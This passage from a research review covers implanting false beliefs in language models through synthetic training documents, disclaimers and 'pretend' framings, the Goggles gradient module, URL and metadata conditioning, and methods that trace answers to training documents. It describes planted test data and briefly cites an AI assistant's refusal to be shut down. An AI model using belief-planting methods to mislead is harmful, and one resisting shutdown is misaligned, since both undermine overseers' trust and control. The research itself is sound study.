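- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that never mention it? A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
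- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a warning that the model was fine-tuned on something false, or a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it?
- **Internal representation.** Does a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones place the implanted claim with the true ones?

Models given the false claim only in their instructions generalized it well but often abandoned it under pressure. Most beliefs implanted by training withstood pressure, except the egregiously false ones.

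Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every training document. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false story and identified its untrue parts. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet the models easily spotted the disclaimer when the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

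An instruction to pretend worked much better. Here the training text consisted of conversations with a chatbot, each preceded by an instruction that gave the false facts, labelled them false and told the model to act as if they were true. With the instruction removed at test time, the model no longer held the belief. Further experiments separated the wording from the format:

| | Training on documents | Training on conversations |
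|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Weaker belief in egregious claims only | Weaker belief in egregious claims only |
| "Pretend this is true" | No belief in egregious claims, and weaker belief in others on a demanding test | No belief in any type of claim |

Neither the format nor the wording was enough on its own. Slocum and colleagues guess that the instruction directs the training into a role-playing part of the model and so leaves its ordinary answers unchanged, but they did not look inside the model to check.

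They also tried to reproduce the effect of source reliability with realistic sources. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, but the choice of source made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, though this changed much more than the text's apparent authority.

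Later work made the failure of disclaimers look worse. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that Mayne and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The models came to believe the claim despite strong denials before and after each document. Mayne and colleagues call this "negation neglect" and found that it also affects behaviour. A model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden picked up the misconduct almost as often as one trained on the same examples without the label.

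The Sheeran result seems to conflict with the finding that disclaimers weaken belief in absurd claims. In Penman's own runs, models treated the claim as false 22% of the time with or without the denials. Model size could matter, since Penman used a model with 8 billion parameters and Slocum and colleagues' main tests used one with 70 billion. The type of claim could matter too, since a pop star winning a race contradicts sports records but is physically possible.

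### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Penman responded by changing how the documents affect the weights, without changing the documents themselves. His module, Goggles, gives what the model learns an "epistemic frame", a stance toward the material such as treating it as fiction.

The model under training is Qwen3-8B. Its original weights stay frozen, and training updates only a LoRA, a small set of additional weights. During ordinary fine-tuning, each document produces a gradient that updates the LoRA. Goggles consists of small networks that take as input this gradient, the activity the document caused in the model, and what the LoRA already contributes, and then add a correction. They operate only while the weights are being updated, and the developer removes them after training, leaving an ordinary LoRA.

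Training Goggles takes two loops. In the inner loop, a new LoRA learns from a set of documents while Goggles adjusts its gradients. In the outer loop, the LoRA answers questions about those documents, and the training program compares its answers with a teacher's. The teacher is the same base model, but its prompt contains the source paragraph and says that the content is fictional. The LoRA sees no such notice. The outer loop minimises

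KL(questions about the claims) + KL(unrelated questions),

where KL measures how far the LoRA's probabilities for each token are from the teacher's. The first term pushes Goggles to impart the frame, and the second penalises it for disturbing anything else. Following every inner step would take too much memory, so the program replays only a few short stretches of each run. The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects and four of the six sets of documents from Mayne and colleagues. Training one module took about 12 hours on 16 H100 processors.

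Penman then froze the module and used it on documents it had not been trained on: the Sheeran documents, another set about an invented dentist in Portland, and documents about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities. Only the documents in the comparison group carried disclaimers. The table gives the share of answers that treated the content as false.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other entities |
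|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with disclaimers | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fiction" frame | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "safety test" frame | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The effect of the frame did not fade over the 656 training steps of the Sheeran and dentist runs. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error. Prior knowledge can't explain the results for the novelists, because the base model had no information about them that could contradict the documents.

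The "safety test" frame comes closest to provenance. Its teacher described the documents as test material that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted in the training data. On the dentist questions, all of which brought up the false claim, models trained with this frame mentioned that origin in 79% of the answers that rejected the content. On the more varied Sheeran questions, they mentioned it in 10% of such answers. They never mentioned it on neutral questions. The mentions were concentrated in answers to questions about whether something was real, which is roughly where a person would mention it.

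This is a better result on the reporting test than the tags achieved, but the record is crude because every document that passes through the module gets the same origin. The model therefore can't identify which of two articles taught it something. The developer also chooses the frame and nothing verifies it, so a model trained this way would name Redwood Research even if the documents came from elsewhere. But a document's writer can't influence the choice of frame by claiming to be a reliable source, unless the claim fools whoever sorts the documents.

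Penman switched Goggles on for the planted documents and off for ordinary text. This is a major limitation, because someone has to know beforehand which is which. The test documents were all false or invented, so the results don't show how Goggles would affect what a model learns from an accurate article about something new to it. A frame also assigns text to a category, such as "fiction", but a newspaper that is right 80% of the time calls for a degree of trust between belief and disbelief.

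The method needs a separate module for each frame, base model and LoRA configuration, and Penman has tested it only on LoRAs for one 8-billion-parameter model. The model also fails to adopt the frame if the later training uses a lower learning rate (smaller steps) than the module was trained with. A simpler method, in-context distillation, trains the model to imitate the teacher's answers directly while it learns the documents. It scored 95% on Sheeran and 100% on the dentist, at least as good as Goggles with the fiction frame, but it needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject.

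### Why a tag can work where a disclaimer fails

In stage one of the tag experiment, the tag showed whether a definition would help the model predict other documents, namely the questions and answers. In the disclaimer experiments, no other document depended on whether the claim was true. Training rewarded the model for predicting the words of a false article, which are the same whether or not the model believes them, so associating the warning with the claim did not improve its predictions.

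Several results fit this hypothesis. A tag that matched the answers half the time did not help predict them and had no effect. Goggles grades a document's effect on later answers, which deliberately provides the link to those answers that the disclaimers lacked.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about invented facts. Each document began with a tag stating its fact, so the tag helped predict the text that followed. They then put new false facts in the tag and questioned the model as an ordinary chatbot. The share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the tag was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Training in which a tag predicts the text can therefore make a model rely more on what the tag says. But this tag stated the claim itself and was still in the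 context at test time, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learns less from an unreliable source.

Before training, when the model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger count such an answer as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Part of the measured rise is therefore probably a loss of source attribution. That loss serves their purpose, but it also shows how training can remove an ability that a system needs if it should report its sources.

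Repetition could also explain much of the contrast. In the tag experiment, each alias had one definition, which the model saw ten times. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents per claim, and found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Suppose a disclaimer halves the effect of each document. Then 40,000 documents with disclaimers would have the same effect as 20,000 without them, which is still more than enough for a plausible claim. Egregious claims needed more documents even without disclaimers, so a weaker effect per document would reduce belief in those claims first, as it did. The tags also never blocked learning completely. In stage one, definitions with the unreliable tag made the model's answers slightly worse than no definition at all, so it was learning some of them.

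The success of "pretend" may need a separate explanation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied instructions that ask for an unwanted trait during training, and suggests that they work by narrowing the gap between what the model already does and what it is trained to do. A smaller gap means less pressure to change the model in general. A chatbot told to pretend that gravity follows an inverse cube law can already give most of the required answers. But advance notice of the false claims can't fully explain the effect, because Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer also summarised them and still failed.

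An experiment could separate prediction from repetition by giving disclaimers a track record. Researchers would first train a model on documents about many invented claims, half of them with a disclaimer, together with separate questions whose answers confirm or contradict each claim. They would then train it on new claims, with and without the disclaimer and with no questions, and compare how strongly it believed each kind. Three versions of the first stage would lead to different predictions:

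| Disclaimers in the first stage | If prediction matters | If only repetition matters |
|---|---|---|
| On the claims that the answers contradict | Disclaimers weaken belief in new claims | No change |
| On claims picked at random | Little effect | No change |
| On the claims that the answers confirm | Disclaimers strengthen belief, or at least stop weakening it | No change |

The third version is the most informative, because the meaning of the words conflicts with their track record. The number of documents per new claim should range from one to 10,000, since a real discount might be visible only before belief saturates. The final questions should also differ in kind from those in the first stage, because otherwise the model could pass by learning to say "no" to a familiar style of question. The indirect tasks that Slocum and colleagues used, such as the one about the bakery's maintenance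 budget, would guard against this.

If the prediction hypothesis is right, it also applies to ordinary pretraining. A web address, or a tag that marks a statement as a claim or a fact, would then affect what a model believes only to the extent that it helps predict text in other documents.

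## Pretraining with each document's web address attached

A crawler collecting web pages for training stores each page's address along with its text. Developers usually discard the address before pretraining. Keeping it adds almost no overhead, and several teams have found that models trained with it need less data to reach the same test scores. It is much less clear whether these models learn which addresses are reliable, because an address also indicates a document's topic and style.

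Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trace the idea to CTRL, a 2019 language model by Keskar and colleagues. CTRL's training documents began with "control codes", such as the name of the source website, and a user could later steer the model's writing by starting a prompt with one of these codes. Gao and colleagues wanted a better general model, one that would benefit from the codes even when nobody supplied them. They called their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". (Metadata are facts about a document, as opposed to its contents.)

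### How MeCo works

For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its site's domain name, not the full address of the page. An article from the English Wikipedia, for example, starts with the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line, then the text. The training program calculates the error only on the document's own tokens, so the model gets no training in predicting the domain name. In early trials, training on the domain name tokens as well made the results slightly worse.

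The last 10% of training, called the cooldown, uses documents without addresses, because people don't normally put a web address in front of their questions. When Gao and colleagues skipped the cooldown, the model averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests with no address in the prompt, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without addresses. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7%.

These figures are for models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data. One percentage point is a small gain, and the team had the resources for only one training run per setting. But MeCo also outperformed ordinary training on two other web datasets and at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

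### What an address changes in a prediction

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 documents that give the year a certain bridge opened. A local archive supplied 300 of them and a travel site supplied 700. The year given is 1932 in 95% of the archive's documents and 10% of the travel site's, and 1923 in all the others.

| What the model sees before the date | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|
| No address | 35.5% |
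| The archive's address | 95% |
| The travel site's address | 10% |

Without an address, the model can at best match the overall frequency, (285 + 70) / 1,000. With one, it can learn two sets of predictions and use the address to select between them. Training favors this conditional prediction because it reduces the average error on the date from 0.94 bits to 0.41 (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss).

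The calculation doesn't depend on when the bridge opened, so every number in the table stays the same even if 1923 is the right year. A model can therefore become very good at reproducing what each site tends to write without learning anything about which site is right.

Someone who already knows which site is right can use this by adding its address to a prompt. Gao and colleagues tried two real addresses on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Their model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Starting from Wikipedia's address also made the model's free writing less toxic.

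When the team invented an address for each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. An ordinary model gained only 0.1 points from the same addresses. The invented sites have no track record, so the gain must come from the words in their names. A hoax site with a scholarly name might get the same benefit, and the forgery test checks for this weakness.

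Developers can also exaggerate an address's influence. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compute the model's scores for the next token with and without the metadata, then push the result beyond the score with metadata:

score = score without + γ × (score with − score without)

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and they mostly used 1.5. In the bridge example, γ = 1.5 turns the archive's 95% into about 99%, so the model would give 1932 a higher probability than the archive's own documents support. Fan and colleagues warn that the resulting numbers are no longer faithful probabilities. The method suits steering style and topic better than expressing degrees of belief.

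### Why the model improves without the address

MeCo's gain on ordinary prompts needs a separate explanation, since those prompts contain no address to indicate what kind of text to expect. One possible explanation comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of factual knowledge each model stored per parameter. One eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, each of which appeared 100 times in training. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people.

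The junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the junk cut capacity by only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures instead of 100, the model stored as much as one trained for 100 exposures without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that a model can identify which domains are rich in knowledge without being told, and learn more from them.

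The junk data in these experiments wasn't false. In a run with 200,000 people in the useful data, each person in the junk data appeared 0.2 times on average, which is too rarely for the model to learn about them. When the junk covered only 1,000 people, each repeated many times, it did no harm. The token therefore separated facts the model could learn from facts it could not. A popular hoax, by contrast, is easy to learn because it is repeated on thousands of pages.

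Gao and colleagues tested whether the address's meaning matters by replacing each domain name with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7%, so the name's meaning doesn't matter for training, although it does for steering. The training benefit comes from indicating which documents belong together. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, or may just form a better-organised representation of the data without distinguishing groups by quality.

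The result with random strings is consistent with both reasons, because a model can learn a track record for a meaningless name, as it did with random tags in fine-tuning. Another result from the same study slightly favours the second reason. Topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well as addresses (56.6%), even though they group documents without regard to who published them.

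### When it helps and when it harms

In Fan and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The gain appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples before the question (47.8% against 46.7%). With the question alone, the two models scored about the same. MeCo showed no advantage in these tests, possibly because the data and evaluation software differed, so the size of the benefit depends on the setup.

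Quality scores and labels for topic and format gave no speed-up. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tested finer labels in *Beyond URLs*. The original quality score had only three values in the dataset. A version with an extra digit matched the 100-billion-token model after 60 billion tokens, as the address had, and free-form topic labels did so after 80 billion. The address may have done better in the first comparison largely because it was the most specific label tested, rather than because it identified the source.

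The second study also tested parts of the address separately. The model attended most to the opening "https://", which was useless by itself. The domain name alone gave about half of the full address's benefit, and the rest of the address, which often summarizes the page, gave a fifth. A full address therefore helps partly by indicating the topic and partly by supplying words that the model can copy.

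In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used strings of symbols from artificial grammars to investigate why the benefit would depend on a long prompt. The grammars have five levels with a choice of two rule sets at each, which makes 32 combinations. The metadata are labels that identify which rule sets produced a string. During training, half of the strings came with labels for some or all of the levels, and the other half came with blanks. The researchers then gave the model the start of a new string, without labels, and checked whether it completed the string grammatically.

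| Levels labelled in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that gets no label has to work out the source from the prompt. In terms of the bridge,

P(year | question) = sum over sites of P(year | question, site) × P(site | question).

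Training with labels gives the model a lot of practice at the first factor and less at the second, because the label often identifies the kind of text. Suppose an archivist's vocabulary in the question should raise the probability of archive-like text to 80%. The probability of 1932 is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%. A model that can't use the vocabulary as a clue relies on the overall mix of text and gives 35.5%. With a longer prompt, both models can identify the kind of text, and the one trained with labels can use its sharper predictions.

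Higuchi and colleagues found direct evidence for this account. In models trained with three or five labels, a probe of the internal activity after five symbols could identify the grammar only slightly better than chance. The grammars differ greatly from natural language, and real text probably reveals its origin sooner than a string of arbitrary symbols. Still, the pattern matches the results on five worked examples, and it is a problem for chatbots because many users type one short question with no hint of a source.

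### Geographic origin

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested conditional prediction on real text in *MAPLE*, using 1,700 questions whose right answers depend on the place, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" They trained some models on news articles that began with the page's address, country and continent, and matching models on the same articles without these lines. At test time, they told both kinds of model the country and continent. They measured how often changing the country moved a model toward the right answer for each of the two places.

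| Model size | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with metadata helped, but much less than tripling the model's size did. Even the best model failed on three quarters of the pairs. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the two- or three-point gain from metadata could be due to chance.

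In further tests, the address alone produced most of the improvement in predicting text, probably because it often contains a country code or the name of a local outlet. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training set, the model predicted that continent's news worse, with or without metadata. MAPLE is good evidence that origin can select between competing facts, but both answers in each pair are correct, so it provides no evidence about reliability.

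### A large model trained with source labels

Most of these experiments use models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger released model, with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. StepFun trained it on more than 17 trillion tokens and began each training example with a readable line giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

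For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict this line as well as the text. StepFun then kept the line in the context but masked its loss, so errors in predicting it no longer changed the weights. The company reasoned that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so all further training effort should go into the text. MeCo masks the loss from the start.

Predicting the line is unlikely to have taught the model to recognise sources. The line comes first, so the model has to guess it before reading any of the text, and the most it can learn is how common each label is and which labels go together. A label at the end would require the model to infer the origin from the text. (Researchers who want models to cite their training documents put document identifiers there.)

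StepFun's description of the scheme includes no comparison with a model trained without the labels. It shows that training with source metadata is practical at this scale, but not how much the labels contribute to the model's performance.

### Reliability, or topic and style

*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a model has learned reliability. Its method, "knowledge coordinate conditioning", replaces the address with three labels: the kind of source, the kind of content, and how long the information is likely to stay valid. A typical prefix is "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". A small language model assigns the labels after reading the address and the text, so a page's wording can influence its source label.

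The team trained a finished MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens with these labels. They then tested it with different prompt prefixes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| TruthfulQA score | Source named in the prefix | Other two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40.4 | A publisher's official FAQ | Instructional, long-term |
| 37.9 | Official academic documentation | Instructional, long-term |
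| 36.6 | None (no prefix) | None |
| 35.4 | Reddit | Discussion, ephemeral |
| 35.1 | 4chan | Opinion, ephemeral |
| 34.8 | A personal page on X | Opinion, ephemeral |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has learned how the character of a source relates to factual reliability. The order of the rows fits this conclusion, but all three labels change between the top and bottom of the table, so the gain could come from "instructional" as easily as from "official". The top two rows differ only in the source. Moving from academic documentation to an FAQ accounts for two thirds of the total gain over no prefix, even though an FAQ is hardly more reliable. The FAQ label may help because an FAQ looks more like the test, which consists of questions and answers.

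TruthfulQA is also an odd measure for models this small. When the team trained models from scratch, an ordinary one with 300 million parameters scored 50.7 after 0.8 billion tokens and 43.4 after 8 billion, presumably because it picked up misconceptions during training. Without a prefix, KoCo's labels raised the final score of the 300-million-parameter model by about five points but lowered that of a 600-million-parameter model by six. If the labels had taught the models which sources to believe, both scores should have risen.

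Results from probes are similarly mixed. In their second study, Fan and colleagues found that training with addresses made it easier to read from a model's internal activity which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article and how high a document's quality score was. Authorship is almost entirely a matter of style. A well-written hoax could get a high quality score, which sounds more like a measure of reliability but comes from a classifier that imitates another model's ratings of educational value.

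On balance, these results show that models learn what kind of text each source publishes. Topic and style are enough to explain nearly everything the experiments found. Reliability may also be part of what the models learn, since sites that explain things carefully are probably right more often than anonymous message boards. Unlike the fine-tuning experiments with random tags, none of these studies varied a source's accuracy while holding everything else fixed.

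A pretraining version would be practical at the model sizes these teams use. Researchers could invent two sites with random names, fill them with articles on the same subjects in the same style, and have one contradict the rest of the training data far more often than the other. Each site would also make some claims found nowhere else. After a cooldown, the researchers would ask about those claims without giving an address. If the model had learned which site was more reliable, it would be more likely to repeat that site's claims than the other's. The researchers would leave out the address because conditional prediction alone would lead a model given the address to repeat whatever that site had said.

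## Models that name the training document behind an answer

Some researchers train a model to answer a question from its weights, without a search, and then name a document from its training data as the source. Putting a web address in front of a training document can change what a model predicts, but it doesn't teach the model to name its sources. Other researchers leave the model as it is and search its training data afterwards.

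The document behind an answer may be one that supports it, which a reader can open to confirm the claim, or one that caused it, without which the model would have answered differently or less confidently. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the two differ. A model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" when completing a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. An obituary would support this answer, but the training passages that seemed to influence it most were about other people named Alemayehu: a professor who writes about Ethiopia and the performer of a song about Addis Ababa. The model had probably guessed the city from the name.

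### Identifiers in the training text

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combines facts about two to four of them. One document says that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and also gives facts about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown and Kyle Goodwin. Its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", the first three letters of each surname in random order.

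The model first learns to predict the documents with their identifiers included. In the second stage, instruction tuning, it learns to answer questions and cite the identifier of the document that contains the answer. The tuning questions cover only half of the documents and the test questions cover the other half, so the model was trained on the identifiers it needs for the test but never on citing them. At test time, software limits the model's citations to identifiers that exist.

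The model's ability to cite documents depended on where the identifier was placed. When the identifier was at the start or end of each document, the model failed to cite the half it hadn't practised citing. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model ties an identifier at the end of a document to the complete text, so it can't recall the identifier from the single fact a question concerns.

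Because the identifiers include letters from surnames, the model could guess part of an identifier from the question. For example, a question about Lora Johnston reveals "joh". With random eight-digit identifiers, the model still cited correctly 39.8% of the time, so most of its ability doesn't depend on the names.

The model's ability to cite its sources depends on training on several versions of each document, with the sentences in a different order each time. When the researchers instead copied facts into other documents, the model answered more questions correctly but its citations didn't improve, probably because each copy ties the fact to another identifier. This is a problem for real training data, where facts are usually repeated across many different documents.

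Putting an identifier after every sentence also increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text the most. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) Training on the artificial biographies raised perplexity even without identifiers, but the repeated identifiers raised it further. Another version adds fewer tokens by placing the identifier once, at the end of the document. The model learns to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. This produced reasonable citations and raised perplexity less, but the model has to write much more text for every answer.

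Each fact in the original collection appears in only one document, so the document that supports an answer is also the only one the model could have learned it from. The experiment therefore can't show which the model would name if the supporting document and the source of its learning were different.

### Active indexing

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on real text. They trained finished models further on 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, plus invented documents that the models couldn't have seen before. They used document titles as identifiers because the models memorised titles much better than numbers.

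Adding the title to the end of each stretch of text, which the researchers call passive indexing, barely worked. When a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of its citations were correct. With the title repeated after each fact, a method that had worked on the biographies, 2.5% were correct. Real documents express facts less uniformly than the biographies did, and answering a question often means paraphrasing or combining facts.

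Active indexing trains the model to go from a document to its contents and from contents back to the document. For the first, another language model writes questions that name a document and ask about something in it, along with detailed answers. For the second, that same model takes related passages from two to four documents and writes a question that needs several of them, with an answer that credits each statement to a title. The extra text is seven times the size of the original collection. The table shows the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations that were correct.

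| Source of the questions | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |

For papers and invented documents, a citation counts as correct if it names the document the question came from. For the other two types, it counts as correct if an automatic check finds that the cited document supports the claim.

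A larger model with 14 billion parameters scored higher on all four sets, from 30.8% to 40.9%. But size alone doesn't enable a model to name the right document. GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers, yet none of its citations were right. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers couldn't limit GPT-4.1 to titles in the collection.

Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles are usually the names of the things people ask about, so a model can guess them. To measure how much guessing helped elsewhere, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone and ranked all the titles by how close their meaning was to each question and its answer. Citations were right 56% of the time when the right title was among the closest, and 40% of the time when dozens or hundreds of other titles were closer. The model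 had learned real links between facts and documents, although a closely related title helped.

A model can also store the link between a document and its title but fail to use it when naming a source. Repeating passive indexing for more rounds raised the share of complete documents whose title the model could supply (the record test) from 27% to 75%, but its score for naming the source of an answer it had just given (the report test) fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing scored 95% on the record test and 54% on the report test.

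Active indexing took 320 hours of processor time on H200 chips, compared with 43 for the passive version. The model needs no documents when it answers, while the retrieval system in the comparison reads about 130 times as many tokens per question. On the invented documents, retrieval was 62% correct when the search was good and 20% when it was poor, compared with 32% for answers from memory. A combined system that tried the fetched documents first, and answered from memory if they seemed insufficient, scored 63% with good search and 33% with poor search.

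Active indexing does not ensure that the source a model cites both caused its answer and supports it. Huang and colleagues argue that it does, because the model learns each fact together with the title of its source. But the models had already been trained on a vast amount of text before the titles were added, so a model can answer from something it learned then and attach a title it learned later. Even for new facts, a model can give the right answer and cite the wrong source. When asked when the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season took place in 2023, the model gave the right date, which comes from an invented article on intramural sports, but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which doesn't contain the date.

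### Searching for the same words

Anyone with a model's full training data can look for sources without changing the model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all of it, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works on a finished answer:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
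2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to match by chance, which are usually long and contain uncommon words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much vocabulary they share with the question and the whole answer.

The tool uses an index for the first step because reading through the data each time would take far too long. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Processing an answer of typical length takes about 4.5 seconds.

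When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data. The user could open a matching document, read them in context and usually find the address of the original page. This helps with checking facts, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. An article that debunks a myth often quotes it, so the article would match an answer that repeats the myth.

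Word-for-word search also misses a source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which break exact matches. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

### Finding the source of a reworded answer

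*DataDignity* measures how well search methods find the training document behind a model's answer when the wording doesn't reveal the source. The researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and altered versions of them, then asked the models five short questions about each article. A search method receives a model's answer and ranks the documents. It succeeds if the right article, or a version that keeps the relevant facts, is in the top ten.

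Some of the altered versions are decoys that keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that matches only on topic will rank the decoys highly.

The researchers also reworded the questions in four ways. They replaced many words with unrelated ones and supplied a key, put each question inside a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly. The table shows how often the search succeeded, averaged over the nine models.

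| Form of the question | Best existing search method | New ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The new method is a small neural network that learns to match answers with their sources and to reject the decoys. It uses features of the text or of the answering model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on the answers for 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. It beat the best older method by an average of 13.2 points across the four reworded forms. This comparison gives the older methods an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of eleven separately for each model and form of question.

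Even so, the new method missed the source of more than four in five answers to indirect questions. Some of these answers may not have drawn on the article at all, because the question confused the model. The method must also be trained on answers whose sources are known. The researchers had such answers because they added the articles to the training data themselves, which an outside auditor of a commercial model can't do.

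The researchers caution that a document's high rank does not prove it caused the model's answer. In this benchmark, the invented facts almost certainly came from an article or one of its versions. With real data, the same method might rank an obituary of Alemayehu Shumye first even if the model had guessed the answer from his name.

### Estimating what one document changed

Researchers can find which part of the text in a model's context produced an answer by deleting a part and running the model again. To do the same for a training document, they would have to retrain the model without it, and finding the most important document would mean repeating this for millions of candidates. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model.

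The program first computes the gradient of the error on the answer, g_a, and then the gradient of the error on a training document, g_d. If N is the number of training documents, removing this one changes the error on the answer by roughly

(1/N) × g_a · H⁻¹g_d.

A large positive value means that the answer would become less likely without the document. Without H, the value would be the product of gradients that helped explain how a model learns more from definitions with a reliable tag. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction. Dividing by H reduces a document's effect in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the weights. The method then repeats the calculation for every candidate document and ranks the results.

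For a model with billions of weights, H has billions of rows and columns, so nobody can compute it exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer named Hal is reluctant to part from its crew. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue existing" in an article about Israeli politics. None of these passages supports the refusal the way a reference supports a fact.

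Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so an answer may have no single document behind it. They could search only a fraction of the training data. The formula also describes a small change near the model's final weights, and retraining can change the model differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of language models in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed documents or changed their weight in training.

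### How often support and cause diverge

Chang and colleagues compared keyword search with TrackStar, a relative of influence functions. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages from the web, then used each method to search those passages for the sources of about 5,400 facts, such as the country a college is in. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient before storing it, but the stored gradients still fill 87 terabytes.

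The researchers measured support by using another model to check whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They measured cause by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | A top-ten passage states the fact | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
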